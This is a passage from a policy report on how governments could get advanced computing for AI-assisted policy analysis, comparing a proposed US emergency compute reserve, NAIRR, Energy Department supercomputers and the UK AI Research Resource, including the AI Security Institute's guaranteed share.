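Between emergencies, the reserve could keep a directory of machines, datasets and contacts, help agencies sign agreements with each other, and explain to officials what advanced computing can do. This work would cost little compared with buying chips.

The participants' main worry was legal authority. They thought agencies could solve most technical problems fairly quickly with effort. But even during a crisis, an agency can take months to get permission to join the reserve or share its machines, and it may need a presidential order or a new law. NASA, for example, would need emergency authority to admit new users to its systems, and the National Institutes of Health would need it to open restricted data. Some participants wanted the power to move emergency work ahead of other jobs.

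Some legal routes already exist. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, FEMA can assign other agencies' resources to a disaster after the president declares one. Participants also listed the Economy Act, under which one agency can pay another for services. The Economy Act might suit policy analysis better, because a department weighing a rent cap would not be responding to a declared disaster.

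The exercise is decent evidence that permissions would slow the reserve down, but it does not show by how much. Most participants came from the organisations that run government computers, and no company took part. Only six questionnaires on agencies' roles and legal powers came back before the event. Agency lawyers might have found further obstacles, or existing powers that the computing staff did not know about.

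The government's own summary was more positive. NITRD (2025), the federal programme that coordinates computing research and commissioned the exercise, wrote in its January 2025 newsletter that the reserve "can work across crises of different scales and functions". Cohen and Patel had found that the reserve could fill many roles, but that a choice among them still had to be made.

### From the pilot office to the present

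By the time of the exercise, the reserve had a pilot program office. The office's page, published by NITRD, lists its members as the Department of Defense, the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health, NSF and NITRD's own coordination office. The list does not include FEMA, which would be an obvious user. The page also gives a different model for the reserve, the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies, although the office's stated goals include agreeing on access in advance as well as positioning resources.

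The shared platform was still far from complete. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) described federal computing as "loosely federated" and said that joining it into one system would take more work. *Everywhere & Nowhere* (2024), a paper on combining different kinds of computers for science, described the whole reserve initiative as "in its early stages".

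On 4 and 5 March 2025, NITRD, NSF and the Department of Energy held the DECIDE workshop near Washington. The workshop was about how computing could support urgent decisions with serious consequences, which brought the reserve closer to policy analysis. A briefing paper for the DECIDE Workshop (2025) gives examples of decisions that governments make and science can only inform, such as how to distribute a newly developed drug, or how to balance lives, hospital capacity and the economy in a pandemic.

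The final report of the DECIDE Workshop (2025) also suggests combining language models with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, to simulate how people might respond to a policy. One speaker, Lav Varshney, thought such simulations could help design policies on food supply and nuclear non-proliferation. Another, Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND, argued that officials facing deep uncertainty should test each option against many possible futures, rather than start from a single prediction, and look for an option that holds up reasonably well in most of them.

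Lempert's method would suit the housing ministry, whose agents could test a rent cap under high and low inflation, or with strong and weak reactions from builders, and report where the policy fails. This takes much more computing than one forecast, which is a fairly good reason to want a reserve. However, the workshop listed possible uses and research needs, and did not show that AI analysis had improved a real policy decision. It also found that decision-makers would need training in AI and tools that could explain their results.

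Workshop participants recommended holding exercises twice a year, with permanent teams to prepare them and several months of follow-up after each. They also proposed a body to coordinate work on the reserve. But the organisers had ruled data-sharing agreements out of scope, so one of the main legal problems from the 2024 exercise remained unresolved. The report still lists creating the reserve as a future task.

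There is little public sign of progress since then. The pilot office's page lists only two activities, the 2024 exercise and the DECIDE workshop. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026, sets out the government's spending on computing research. None of its 12 programme areas is specifically for the reserve, and its list of abbreviations has no entry for it. This is weak evidence, because an agency could fund a small office from a broader budget, but a reserve with a fifth more machines at several agencies would probably appear in the supplement.

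### What an official could get from it

Existing operators would keep control of their chips. The program office would own few machines or none, and would depend on providers' commitments. In a crisis, it could allocate the capacity that providers released, with the oversight body approving the rules. A department that already ran its own cluster could act sooner by clearing some of its own jobs from it.

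The blueprint barely addresses who would control an AI model. The council wrote it in 2021, when crisis computing mostly meant simulation and data analysis, and it mentions machine learning only as one tool among several. It provides for software, so the office could install an open-weight model on the machines in advance. Access to a closed frontier model would depend on its developer joining as a provider, and the events of 2026 showed that such access can disappear quickly.

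How quickly the reserve can be used depends on both the computers and the paperwork. Supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, and *The Technologies Required for Fusing HPC and Real-Time Data* (Gibb, Nash and colleagues, 2020) identified unlimited waiting times in these queues as a major obstacle to using the machines in disasters. According to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2024), a number of centres around the world have since made progress in letting urgent jobs start at once. An operator may therefore be able to free capacity before the agencies' lawyers have agreed on who may use it.

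A ministry with a Friday deadline would need to keep the chips for several days, even if its first job didn't have to start immediately. Officials would read a first comparison, object to an assumption and ask the agents to revise it. If each new request joined the end of the queue, the analysis could easily miss the deadline.

Officials probably could not use the reserve for their own analysis. Participants in the 2024 exercise listed the White House, Congress, governors and local authorities as possible users, but these were brainstorming notes and did not change the blueprint's rules. According to another note, only Defense Department users with security clearances can run work on that department's supercomputers. Even if the department agreed to help, most officials would therefore have to ask a cleared colleague to run the analysis for them.

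Under the blueprint as written, an agency would most likely use the reserve indirectly, by putting a question to scientists who would apply for computing time and publish what they found. That could work well for modelling a flood, but it would be a poor way to compare options that a minister has not yet announced.

### What confidential advice would require

The blueprint contradicts itself on secrecy. The council argues in its lessons from the pandemic that the reserve must go beyond open research to sensitive and mission-critical work, but in its rules for users it still asks for a plan to release data and code to the public. The simplest fix would be to add a second category of user for named government offices, with no duty to publish. Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested delaying the release of results, which might be enough for some government analysis, but not for personal records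 or for options an agency might want to consider again.

Those offices would also need a quicker way to apply. Scientists who apply must explain their method and its expected benefits to reviewers, but a policy office should not have to show a draft policy to a panel of outside scientists. Instead, a senior official could certify that the request supported a real decision, and the program office could check only the request's size and security needs.

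The machines would have to be suitable for private data, so providers would need to keep a department's files and questions separate from other users' work and limit what their own staff could see. An agency could arrange this on a few machines well before a crisis. Doing so on 43 members' systems at once would be much harder and largely unnecessary.

The triggers are harder to choose. If the reserve opened only after a declared disaster, officials could not use it for many of the decisions they might want help with, including the rent cap. But if any urgent decision could open it, departments would soon label most of their decisions urgent. Setting aside a small permanent share for government analysis and keeping the larger reserve for disasters would avoid this problem. In the example above, one rack of 72 linked chips would be 12% of the 600 that the agency released. Such a share would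 still displace some research, but the amount would be known in advance, and policy staff would not have to compete with people planning an evacuation.

Agencies would need to sign the permissions beforehand, install a model, test it on their own past decisions and include the eventual users in the exercises. The 2024 participants suggested inviting senior officials who could approve the use of machines. A rehearsal for policy advice would go further by giving a department a question and confidential data on Monday, with a real deadline of Friday, to test whether it could produce a usable answer in time.

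## US research computing: the National AI Research Resource and the national laboratories

The emergency reserve is still mostly a plan, but two other American programmes already give people outside the big AI companies time on advanced chips. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines federally funded machines with cloud credits and model access donated by companies. The Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories, and since late 2025 it has announced several new systems designed for AI. Both programmes exist for research, though a policy office that knows its needs several weeks ahead might be able to get access to either.

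### How NAIRR shares out computing time

NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched NAIRR in January 2024 as a two-year pilot to help researchers whose institutions could not afford enough chips for serious work on AI. According to NSF, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations joined. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and NSF opened up university machines it already funded. Most of the other agencies offered datasets or expertise.

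Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud, where researchers could also use OpenAI's models. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, and Anthropic offered Claude to 10 researchers working on climate change. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, put industry's contributions in 2025 at $80 million a year, compared with $30 million that NSF had invested. Companies presumably value their credits at the price they charge customers, so the real gap may be smaller.

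Researchers and teachers at US universities, non-profits and small companies can apply, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* also lists federal, state and local agencies as eligible. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) requires the research or course to have an AI component, and some machines have further conditions.

Applicants describe their project in no more than three pages, and reviewers consider proposals about once a month. A request that arrives by the 15th gets an answer by the end of the month, and a successful project receives computing time for a year. The wait is therefore about two weeks at best, and about six for a team that just misses the cut-off. Teams can also apply for start-up awards of up to three months to test code before making a full request, and these applications take about two weeks to review, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot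 for AI Research* (2026).

The projects are mostly ordinary academic research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team training a model to recognise crop pests and another using AI to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A third tested whether an attacker could manipulate coding assistants into inserting malicious code.

### From a pilot to a permanent programme

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the resource permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and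 educators.

The award pays for people and software. The center will coordinate the agencies and companies that supply computing, build a single website for requesting it, and train and support users. It will also gradually take over work that separate teams did during the pilot.

None of the listed tasks involves buying chips, and $7 million a year would not buy many. At the $5 per GPU hour that SpaceX was asking for older chips, the center's whole budget would rent 1.4 million GPU hours a year, enough to keep about 160 chips running. NSF intended this, as its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, had asked for a "lean" organisation. NAIRR's capacity will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. A separate NSF programme has about $100 million for some ten regional hubs, which may add some capacity.

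### How much computing NAIRR has

In August 2025 Nagar and Eaves wrote that NAIRR provided about 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second), roughly equal to 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They considered this too little for the country's researchers. It is about 0.3% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone. The same figures for NAIRR had appeared a year earlier in *The NAIRR Pilot*, an estimate by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University.

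Divided among 5,000 chips, 3.77 exaFLOPS is 754 trillion calculations per second each, about what Nvidia quotes for the slower version of the H100. The faster version performs about 990 trillion, so about 3,800 of those would provide the same total.

The figure's age is a bigger problem. Summit accounted for 87.5% of it, and the Department of Energy planned to retire Summit in October 2024, ten months before Nagar and Eaves published. The other machines add up to only 0.47 exaFLOPS, or about 625 H100s. But CSET counted only the six publicly funded systems available in April 2024 and excluded company donations. One donor, the chipmaker Cerebras, offered up to four exaFLOPS, which would exceed the six systems' total if measured the same way.

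The estimate also covers whole machines, and NAIRR's users get only part of their time. CSET worked out that the pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. At 3.77 × 10¹⁸ a second, the machines would get through that in about ten days:

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 850,000 seconds

This equals the work of about 135 H100s running at full speed for a year. The true figure was somewhat higher, because CSET had to leave out some hours that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a particular machine. The CSET figure is still a much better guide to what the pilot could hand out in 2024 than 5,000 chips.

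Nobody appears to have published a newer total, but public capacity has grown. Horizon, an NSF-funded supercomputer in Texas with 4,000 Nvidia chips, opened to its first users in November 2026. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) gives its speed as 20 exaFLOPS for AI work. That figure probably includes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which doubles the rating and which CSET does not count. Even at half that speed, Horizon would be more than two and a half times as powerful as CSET's six systems combined. Nexus, a smaller machine with 128 of Nvidia's top chips and 304 lesser ones, opened at Georgia Tech in October (Georgia Tech, 2026).

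The director of the Texas centre expects the NSF facility built around Horizon to supply NAIRR's users. It is unclear how much of Horizon's time those users will get, so any new total would be a guess.

### The Energy Department's new machines

NAIRR borrows most of its capacity, whereas the Department of Energy has its own laboratories, with the buildings, power supplies and staff to run some of the world's fastest computers. In October 2025 the department announced several AI systems, and it has since linked three of them to the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science.

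| System | Laboratory | AI chips | Ownership | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | More than 4,000, from AMD | AMD and the department invest jointly; the laboratory leases and operates it | Running since 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000, from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; owner unclear | In development |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000, from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; owner unclear | In development, no delivery date |

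Lux is the only one of the three in use. In November 2026 it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. An Oak Ridge official said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory is leasing the system and provides the space, power and cooling. Even with a lease and a willing partner, Lux took about a year to go from announcement to operation.

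The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for the department, gives half of Lux's time to the Genesis Mission and the other half to AMD and paying partners. The Genesis half is about 14 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to 1,600 chips running constantly. That is more than ten times what NAIRR had allocated in 2024, and the chips are newer.

The Argonne machines would be far larger, but it is too early to count them as public capacity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes "shared investments and shared computing power", so the companies will presumably keep some of the computing time. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear in August 2026 who was paying for Solstice or where it would be built. He thinks Equinox will be a section of Oracle's cloud inside Argonne's data centre,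 in which case Oracle might operate it. The department had planned to receive Equinox in 2026, but Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* still described both systems as being in the early stages of development around mid-2026.

Oak Ridge expects another AI system, Discovery, in 2028. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, plans two systems at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026).

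### Who sets the Genesis Mission's priorities

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and data so that scientists can use AI across all of them. The order names six priority areas, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department then chose 26 challenges, most of which came from projects its laboratories were already running, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

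The White House has since taken a larger role. In July 2026 its science director, Michael Kratsios, announced new national challenges and more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, lists health, energy, infrastructure, affordability and faster weapons design among the themes. The Department of Energy also announced the first 278 projects it would fund. A consortium of more than 340 companies, universities and laboratories takes part, but the White House and the department set the overall direction.

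Much of the $5 billion will go to research awards rather than new chips, and some of it may not be new money. Lockwood argues that the department funded earlier Genesis programmes, such as the $293 million announced in March 2026, by relabelling existing research budgets. It is still unclear how much of the July commitment is new.

Central direction has an advantage for government analysis. If the White House wanted Lux to help departments compare policies, it could add that to the list of challenges without first persuading a panel of academic reviewers. Genesis already goes beyond pure science, so this would be a smaller step than it sounds. IFP describes it as an effort to use AI in everything the department does. *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*, from GovCIO Media, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate joined in July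 to make critical software more secure. But securing software is a technical problem, and nobody has yet proposed a Genesis challenge on a policy question such as rent caps.

### Control over chips, models and timing

NAIRR controls very few chips. Each university, laboratory or company runs its own machines, and the operations center can only coordinate their work. NSF has some influence over the machines it pays for, but it has no obvious way to make Microsoft or Nvidia displace a commercial customer. The year-long awards also leave little spare capacity, so NSF would have to interrupt approved projects to free up machines quickly.

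The Department of Energy is in a stronger position with Lux. Its Oak Ridge laboratory decides what runs on the Genesis half and can adjust how much of the machine handles queued jobs and how much runs continuous services, such as an inference service for officials. The department could therefore redirect some of the chips quickly once it had decided whose research should wait. The paid half is harder to redirect because partners buy time for six months to five years.

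Researchers use closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through NAIRR on the companies' terms, but they can also run an open-weight model on a university machine. Argonne operates an inference service that gives researchers access to a range of large language models on the laboratory's own computers. Most of these are presumably open-weight models, which a developer could not withdraw.

Argonne's service is probably the closest thing in American civilian computing to what the housing ministry in the earlier example would need, because the chips, weights and engineers are all in a government-funded laboratory. However, the service is for scientists. The department also has agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, but a collaboration agreement does not by itself give a laboratory the weights of a frontier model.

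### Do donations recreate the dependence?

NAIRR relies on contributions from some of the developers whose choices a reserve is meant to guard against. These donors decide how much to give, whether to renew, and often what their contributions can be used for. Anthropic's offer, for example, was limited to climate research.

Credits would be especially unreliable in a shortage because they cover the cost of computing without reserving any chips. If Microsoft's data centres were full, a researcher with credits would have to wait like any other small customer, and perhaps longer, because Microsoft would earn more from customers who paid cash.

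In NAIRR's defense, a broker with many suppliers can withstand the loss of one better than an agency with only one. If an office had been using Claude through NAIRR when Trump banned Anthropic's products in February 2026, NAIRR could have offered it OpenAI's models instead. A competent team can also move an open-weight model from one company's cloud to another, though this takes some work.

The reply is less convincing for frontier models, because few of the 28 partners have any to offer. Many of the others gave data, training or software. Microsoft's offer included OpenAI's models, so a dispute with OpenAI could affect both companies' donations. Having more suppliers also gives little protection against a general shortage, because they would probably all run short at the same time.

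A better defence of NAIRR is that its publicly funded machines would still be there if every company left. This wasn't worth much after Summit's planned retirement, when the remaining systems in CSET's count amounted to about 625 H100s. It is worth much more now that Horizon is running, provided that NAIRR's users get a decent share of it. A government building a reserve on NAIRR should count only the publicly funded machines as guaranteed. It could also replace some donations with contracts for a fixed minimum of computing time, which would cost money but would be enforceable.

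The Energy Department depends on companies too. It needs AMD's agreement to keep Lux, and if Oracle operates Equinox, the government might have no more control over that machine than over computers it uses under an ordinary cloud contract. But Lux is in the laboratory's building and the laboratory's staff run it, so AMD could not cut off access overnight.

### Could a federal policy office use either today?

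Suppose the rent question came up at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). As a federal agency, HUD appears eligible for NAIRR, but it could not get an answer by Friday. Reviewers might also doubt that comparing rent policies counts as AI research. The NAIRR Pilot originally instructed applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several institutions would read the requests, so HUD could hardly describe options in a request that the secretary had not announced.

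HUD could still use NAIRR to prepare. A study of how well AI agents analyse past housing decisions would have a clear AI component and could rely on published evidence. After a year, HUD would have a method it had tested on housing decisions, but it would need other computing capacity to run it.

Lux offers a more direct route, because Oak Ridge sells time to public bodies as well as companies. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has eight chips, so this is 1.4 million GPU hours, enough to run about 320 chips continuously for the six months. NAIRR's operations center could rent the same amount at SpaceX's price with its entire annual budget. A single policy office would struggle to use that much, but several departments could share it.

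Oak Ridge lets partners use their hours on anything from one node to nearly the full machine, and the minimum purchase would cover 3,200 chips for 18 days. Departments could run a small service in quiet months and save most of their hours for a crisis, which comes close to a compute reserve. But the advertised terms do not guarantee that thousands of chips would be free on the day departments asked for them, since other partners may want them too.

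HUD would also have to bring a model it was allowed to install, most likely an open-weight one. Lux's security controls permit export-controlled data but do not yet support protected health information, so some departments could not use all their records. Oak Ridge advertises Lux for AI-driven research. The terms do not rule out policy analysis, but HUD would need to settle with the laboratory whether that use is allowed, well before it had a deadline.

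## The UK AI Research Resource and its guaranteed shares for state bodies

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a small group of public supercomputers that scientists, companies and public bodies can use for free. It serves much the same purpose as NAIRR in the United States, but the British government has also promised two of its own bodies a dedicated share of the computing time. One of them, the AI Security Institute (AISI), uses AIRR to study the risks of advanced AI. Its share is probably Britain's closest equivalent to a compute reserve for the state's own work, although it does not cover general policy analysis.

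### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

In November 2023 the government tripled its investment in AIRR to £300 million. The larger of the first two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, had a budget of £225 million, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. According to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the machine sits in what look like four large shipping containers instead of a conventional building. This helped the university get from funding to full operation in under two years, when three to five is typical.

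*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics, which evaluated AIRR for the government, called the speed "remarkable". But the government had expected researchers to start using the machines in summer 2024, and the full Isambard-AI system did not take its first ordinary users until August 2025.

Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is much smaller, with 1,024 Intel chips. Cambridge launched a newer machine, Zenith, in June 2026, after a £36 million public investment (Varsity, *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*). In October Zenith replaced Dawn on the main access route for small projects, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI is the main public funder of British research and manages access to AIRR jointly with the government.

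The government pays for Isambard-AI, but the University of Bristol operates it. Under the grant terms in the university's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the university spends public money on hardware, staff, electricity and security, so it is presumably the machine's legal owner. UKRI and the government decide who gets most of the computing time. The grant ends in December 2029, with an option for one more year. A guaranteed share of Isambard-AI would be of little use if nobody paid to run it after that.

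### The twentyfold expansion

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the prime minister broke up in July 2026, set out the government's plans to 2030 in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The department committed more than £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", and up to £750 million more for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027.

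These exaFLOPS are not comparable with the ones CSET used to measure NAIRR. Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the original 21 exaFLOPS, or about 3,900 trillion calculations a second per chip, four times the rate of the faster H100 in the earlier comparison. DSIT presumably counted lower-precision calculations and included the speedup from skipping zeros. By CSET's method, Isambard-AI would have about 5.4 exaFLOPS, still more than the 3.77 that NAIRR's six public systems had in 2024.

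The 2030 target is equivalent to about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. This would be a very large public resource, but only about 6% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Progress has been slow. In an April 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that both machines had the same number of chips as when AIRR launched in July 2025. Zenith has since added capacity at the smaller site, but AIRR is probably still much closer to 21 exaFLOPS than to 420. DSIT partly planned for this, expecting annual investment to rise gradually and pass £300 million in 2029. Chips bought later will also provide more computing power for the same money. The target may therefore still be achievable, but a government that needs computing power in 2027 cannot count on having most of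 the planned capacity by then.

Demand is growing too. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year now and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced compute. These figures are hard to reconcile. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU hours, but Isambard-AI could supply only 47.7 million a year if every chip ran without a break:

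5,448 × 24 × 365 ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours

The 15% may be inflated, because Technopolis's survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines. AIRR's real share of British compute is likely to be far smaller.

### How researchers and companies get time

The largest recent competition was the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which opened in June and offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Universities, companies and public bodies could each apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months. The upper limit is the same as the minimum purchase on Lux, but AIRR's users do not pay for their hours.

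Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), each applicant had to review up to five other applicants' proposals and rate each from one to five stars. Applicants who missed the review deadline lost their own bids. UKRI used separate pools of reviewers so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking down a rival.

After the reviews, each proposal went into one of three tiers. The top tier received hours first, and the middle tier could receive any that remained. If there were not enough hours for every proposal in a tier, UKRI could choose among them partly at random. A partial lottery is a reasonable way to decide between research projects of similar quality, but a ministry could not plan on getting hours that way. It would also have had to wait more than five weeks after applications closed, because the earliest start date was 24 August.

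The Gateway route is quicker. It offers up to 10,000 GPU hours, which a project must use within three months. One member of staff reviews each application, and UKRI aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. The route also uses a partial lottery if there is not enough GPU time for everyone, and it favours people who have not used AIRR before.

Start-ups can apply through the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Each can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. In its first three months the unit received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, about 17 months of Isambard-AI's maximum output. It responded by doubling the time available to start-ups, as Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute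 Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) announced in June.

London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the early phase, but that demand was beginning to reach the machines' limits, particularly as the unit allocated more computing time. If an emergency happened now, few idle chips might be available.

The government added a call for access to commercial cloud computing on 17 July 2026, the day the open call closed, according to the history of the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025). DSIT had argued in the roadmap that cloud services would give AIRR extra capacity at short notice, especially for inference. Such capacity would suit a ministry's AI agents. But as with NAIRR's cloud credits, the government could rely on it in a shortage only if it had contracted for a fixed amount.

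### The two guaranteed shares

DSIT promised in the roadmap to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, and each would decide how to use its share. AISI therefore does not have to submit every experiment to a panel of scientists or enter a lottery, which is a considerable advantage over an ordinary public body.

The idea dates from 2023, when the government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, "priority access" to AIRR. Priority access puts a user ahead of others in the queue. A dedicated share goes further by letting the user plan work months ahead, regardless of who else applies.

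The Sovereign AI Unit passes its computing time on to companies, so its share is a form of industrial support. AISI's own staff use its share to test AI models, simulate attacks on them and study the risks they pose. University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* confirms that the institute was using Isambard-AI for research on these risks. The government said in 2023 that such work would support its policy. AISI is therefore the better precedent for a ministry, although its researchers study AI itself and do not use it to compare options on housing or tax.

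The government does not appear to have published the size of either share, though it has for other groups. For example, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside 6 million GPU hours over three years for one group of research fellows.

| User | GPU hours | Who decides how to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway projects | Up to 10,000 each | UKRI and the government |
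| Projects in the June 2026 open call | 50,000 to 1.4 million each, up to 8 million in total | UKRI and the government, after applicants review each other |
| Turing AI Pioneer fellows | 6 million in total over three years | UKRI, according to the fellows' needs |
| Start-ups | Up to 1 million each, total unpublished | Sovereign AI Unit |
| AISI | Unpublished | AISI |

The size of the guaranteed share has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is generous or whether the government is honouring it. AISI could have access to hundreds of chips all year, or to a few dozen.

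The guarantee's legal basis also seems weak. DSIT made it in a policy paper presented to Parliament, and a later government could change it without legislation. The grant terms for Isambard-AI require the university to support research by public bodies, and they name the Taskforce, but the project description sets no minimum number of hours. AISI is part of a government department, so it probably could not sue another one for computing time. In practice the guarantee depends on ministers continuing to support it, which they can do fairly easily while they are paying for the machine.

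When DSIT wrote the roadmap, it was responsible for AIRR, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The July 2026 reorganisation moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AIRR went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The Cabinet Office issued the Sovereign AI Unit's investment announcement in November, so the unit has probably moved there too.

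If AISI and university scientists wanted the same chips, two departments would now have to agree on who gets them. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has warned that moving DSIT's responsibilities will cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. But the move could help policy analysis, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for spreading AI across the civil service and one of its bodies has guaranteed time on a supercomputer.

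### Redirecting capacity in an emergency

AIRR has a written rule for interrupting approved projects, which NAIRR seems to lack. In the open call, UKRI and BIST reserved the right to pause access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promised to give as much notice as possible and help researchers reschedule their work. DSIT had already stated in the roadmap that it would use AIRR to respond quickly in crises such as public health threats and security scenarios.

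AISI could probably respond fastest, because it controls its own share and can pause its other experiments. If criminals were found to be using a new AI model to attack hospitals, for example, AISI could start studying the model the same day, provided it had access, and advise ministers on what to do. This would fall within its existing role and need no new rules.

If AISI needed more chips than its share provided, UKRI and BIST would have to pause other users' jobs. The 8 million GPU hours in the open call equal about 900 chips running constantly for a year, or 1,800 if every project finished in six months. Pausing all of those projects would free between a sixth and a third of Isambard-AI. An operator can usually stop jobs quickly, but the government has not said how urgent a need must be, who would make the decision or how much notice researchers would get. Officials could lose a day or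 two arguing about these questions at the start of a crisis.

A short crisis would disrupt research only modestly. Taking half of Isambard-AI for a week would use about 458,000 GPU hours, or 1% of the machine's yearly maximum. Researchers modelling proteins for heart disease or mapping air pollution might have to wait a few days. A pause of several months would be much more damaging, and the promise to reschedule would be hard to keep on a machine that was already full, because each delayed project would take time from another.

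University researchers would probably lose computing time first. The pause clause is in the terms of the open call that many of them used, whereas DSIT wanted AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit to have sustained capacity. Sharing the loss would be fairer, but a start-up running out of money may be less able to survive a long pause than a university. The government could decide in advance the order in which users lose time, and publish it.

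### Could a department analyse policy there?

If the housing ministry ran 72 chips for the five full days before its Friday deadline, it would use 8,640 GPU hours, less than a single Gateway award. It would occupy about 1.3% of Isambard-AI during that time, so finding enough chips would not be its main problem.

It would have to apply about a month ahead, and it could not save the awarded hours for later because they expire after three months. It could apply repeatedly, since Gateway does not limit the number of applications, but each application must describe a separate project and might not be selected in the lottery.

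The rules on what AIRR can be used for are a bigger obstacle. Public bodies can use it only for research and development. The terms of the Isambard-AI grant use the definition in the Frascati Manual, an international guide, which requires research to seek new knowledge and have an uncertain outcome. Gateway's reviewers also look for a novel use of AI and some benefit to wider research or innovation. A study of whether AI agents can predict the effects of past rent caps would have a good chance of approval, but advice for a minister on which policy to announce that week probably would not qualify, even if the agents did the same calculations.

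Reviewers could also learn what the ministry was considering. Under the open call, up to five rival applicants could read its proposal, although they would have to keep it confidential. Gateway applications are more private because they go only to staff at UKRI and BIST, but the ministry would still have to describe its project in general terms.

Protecting the analysis itself would take more preparation. The British government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and most advice on rent policy would be Official. Departments keep a lot of Official material on commercial cloud services, so the classification would not by itself rule out a university machine. The ministry would need assurance that other users could not reach its files, and that only a few vetted administrators in Bristol could. Secret material would require a separate, accredited system and staff with higher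 clearance, which would be very difficult to arrange on a machine that the university designed for hundreds of outside projects.

If the ministry used tenants' records, data protection law would require a contract setting out what the university could do with them. The ministry would probably also have to assess the risks to the tenants before it started. It could avoid much of this by removing names and addresses, as long as nobody could identify people from what remained. These tasks are normal for a government department, but they could easily take longer than the analysis.

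DSIT wanted AISI to do its computing in "trusted environments". If AISI already has a secure section on Isambard-AI, building a similar one for the ministry might be the quickest solution. Another possibility is the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, which Cambridge plans to set up with AMD and Dell. IET's *UK sovereign AI lab to be hosted at the University of Cambridge* reports that public bodies could build and test AI tools there.

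The ministry would also have to supply a model, most likely an open-weight one, because even a guaranteed share of AIRR's chips does not include a right to any developer's weights. AISI's share, for example, did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1.

### A third guaranteed share

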